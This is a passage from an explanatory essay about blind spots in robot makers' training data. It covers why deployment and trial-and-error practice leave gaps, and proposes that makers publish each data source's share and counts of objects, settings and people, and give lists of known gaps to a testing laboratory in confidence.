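Deployment can quickly fill a common gap in a maker's data. If its robots attempt 100,000 tasks, and 4% of those fall in a gap where the robots fail 90% of the time, the maker will have 3,600 failures to learn from. But if it sells only to warehouses, it will have none from kitchens. It will also lack failures involving awkward drawers if installers turn down homes that have them, or if owners stop asking the robot to open them. The maker also can't learn from failures that nobody notices.

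Practice by trial and error has similar limits. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* reports that such practice made policies more robust to moderate changes, but that performance fell under larger ones. When the researchers gradually widened the range of starting conditions, a policy became about as robust as one trained on 50 demonstrations. *From Prior to Pro* (2026), which refines pretrained policies through trial and error, warns that these policies may still inherit biases from their datasets or act unsafely in unfamiliar conditions.

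Each maker learns from its own customers, so robots deployed in different markets should come to share fewer failures. But if makers all start with warehouse picking, they will collect data on very similar boxes, and their robots may enter homes with the same gaps in their training.

### What makers would have to publish

To judge whether a robot maker's own data removes the blind spots it inherits, outsiders would need to know what share of the training data came from each source and how many examples covered each kind of object, setting and person. A list of partners or a total number of hours is not enough. A maker could publish those shares and counts without releasing any recordings.

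| What to publish | What outsiders could then work out |
|---|---|
| Each source's share, with its version and filters | How much data two makers have in common |
| The starting model, and the data and methods used to adapt it | What the robot may have inherited or forgotten |
| Collection firms and recording equipment | Whether separate datasets are likely to resemble each other |
| Numbers of distinct objects, rooms, sites and people | Which situations both makers lack |
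| Results outside the post-training setting, and known failures | Which gaps the maker's own data left open |

The counts should cover pretraining and post-training separately, because five demonstrations in one kitchen and five hundred hours in a hundred kitchens may both appear as "drawer opening". They should also include zeros, because if two makers each report no recordings of people using wheelchairs, a buyer can see the common gap even if the makers share no data.

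Known gaps are the most sensitive item, since competitors and lawyers could use them. Makers could give their lists of gaps to a testing laboratory in confidence. The laboratory could then check whether several makers had listed the same situations, or whether one maker's robot failed in situations that only another maker had listed.
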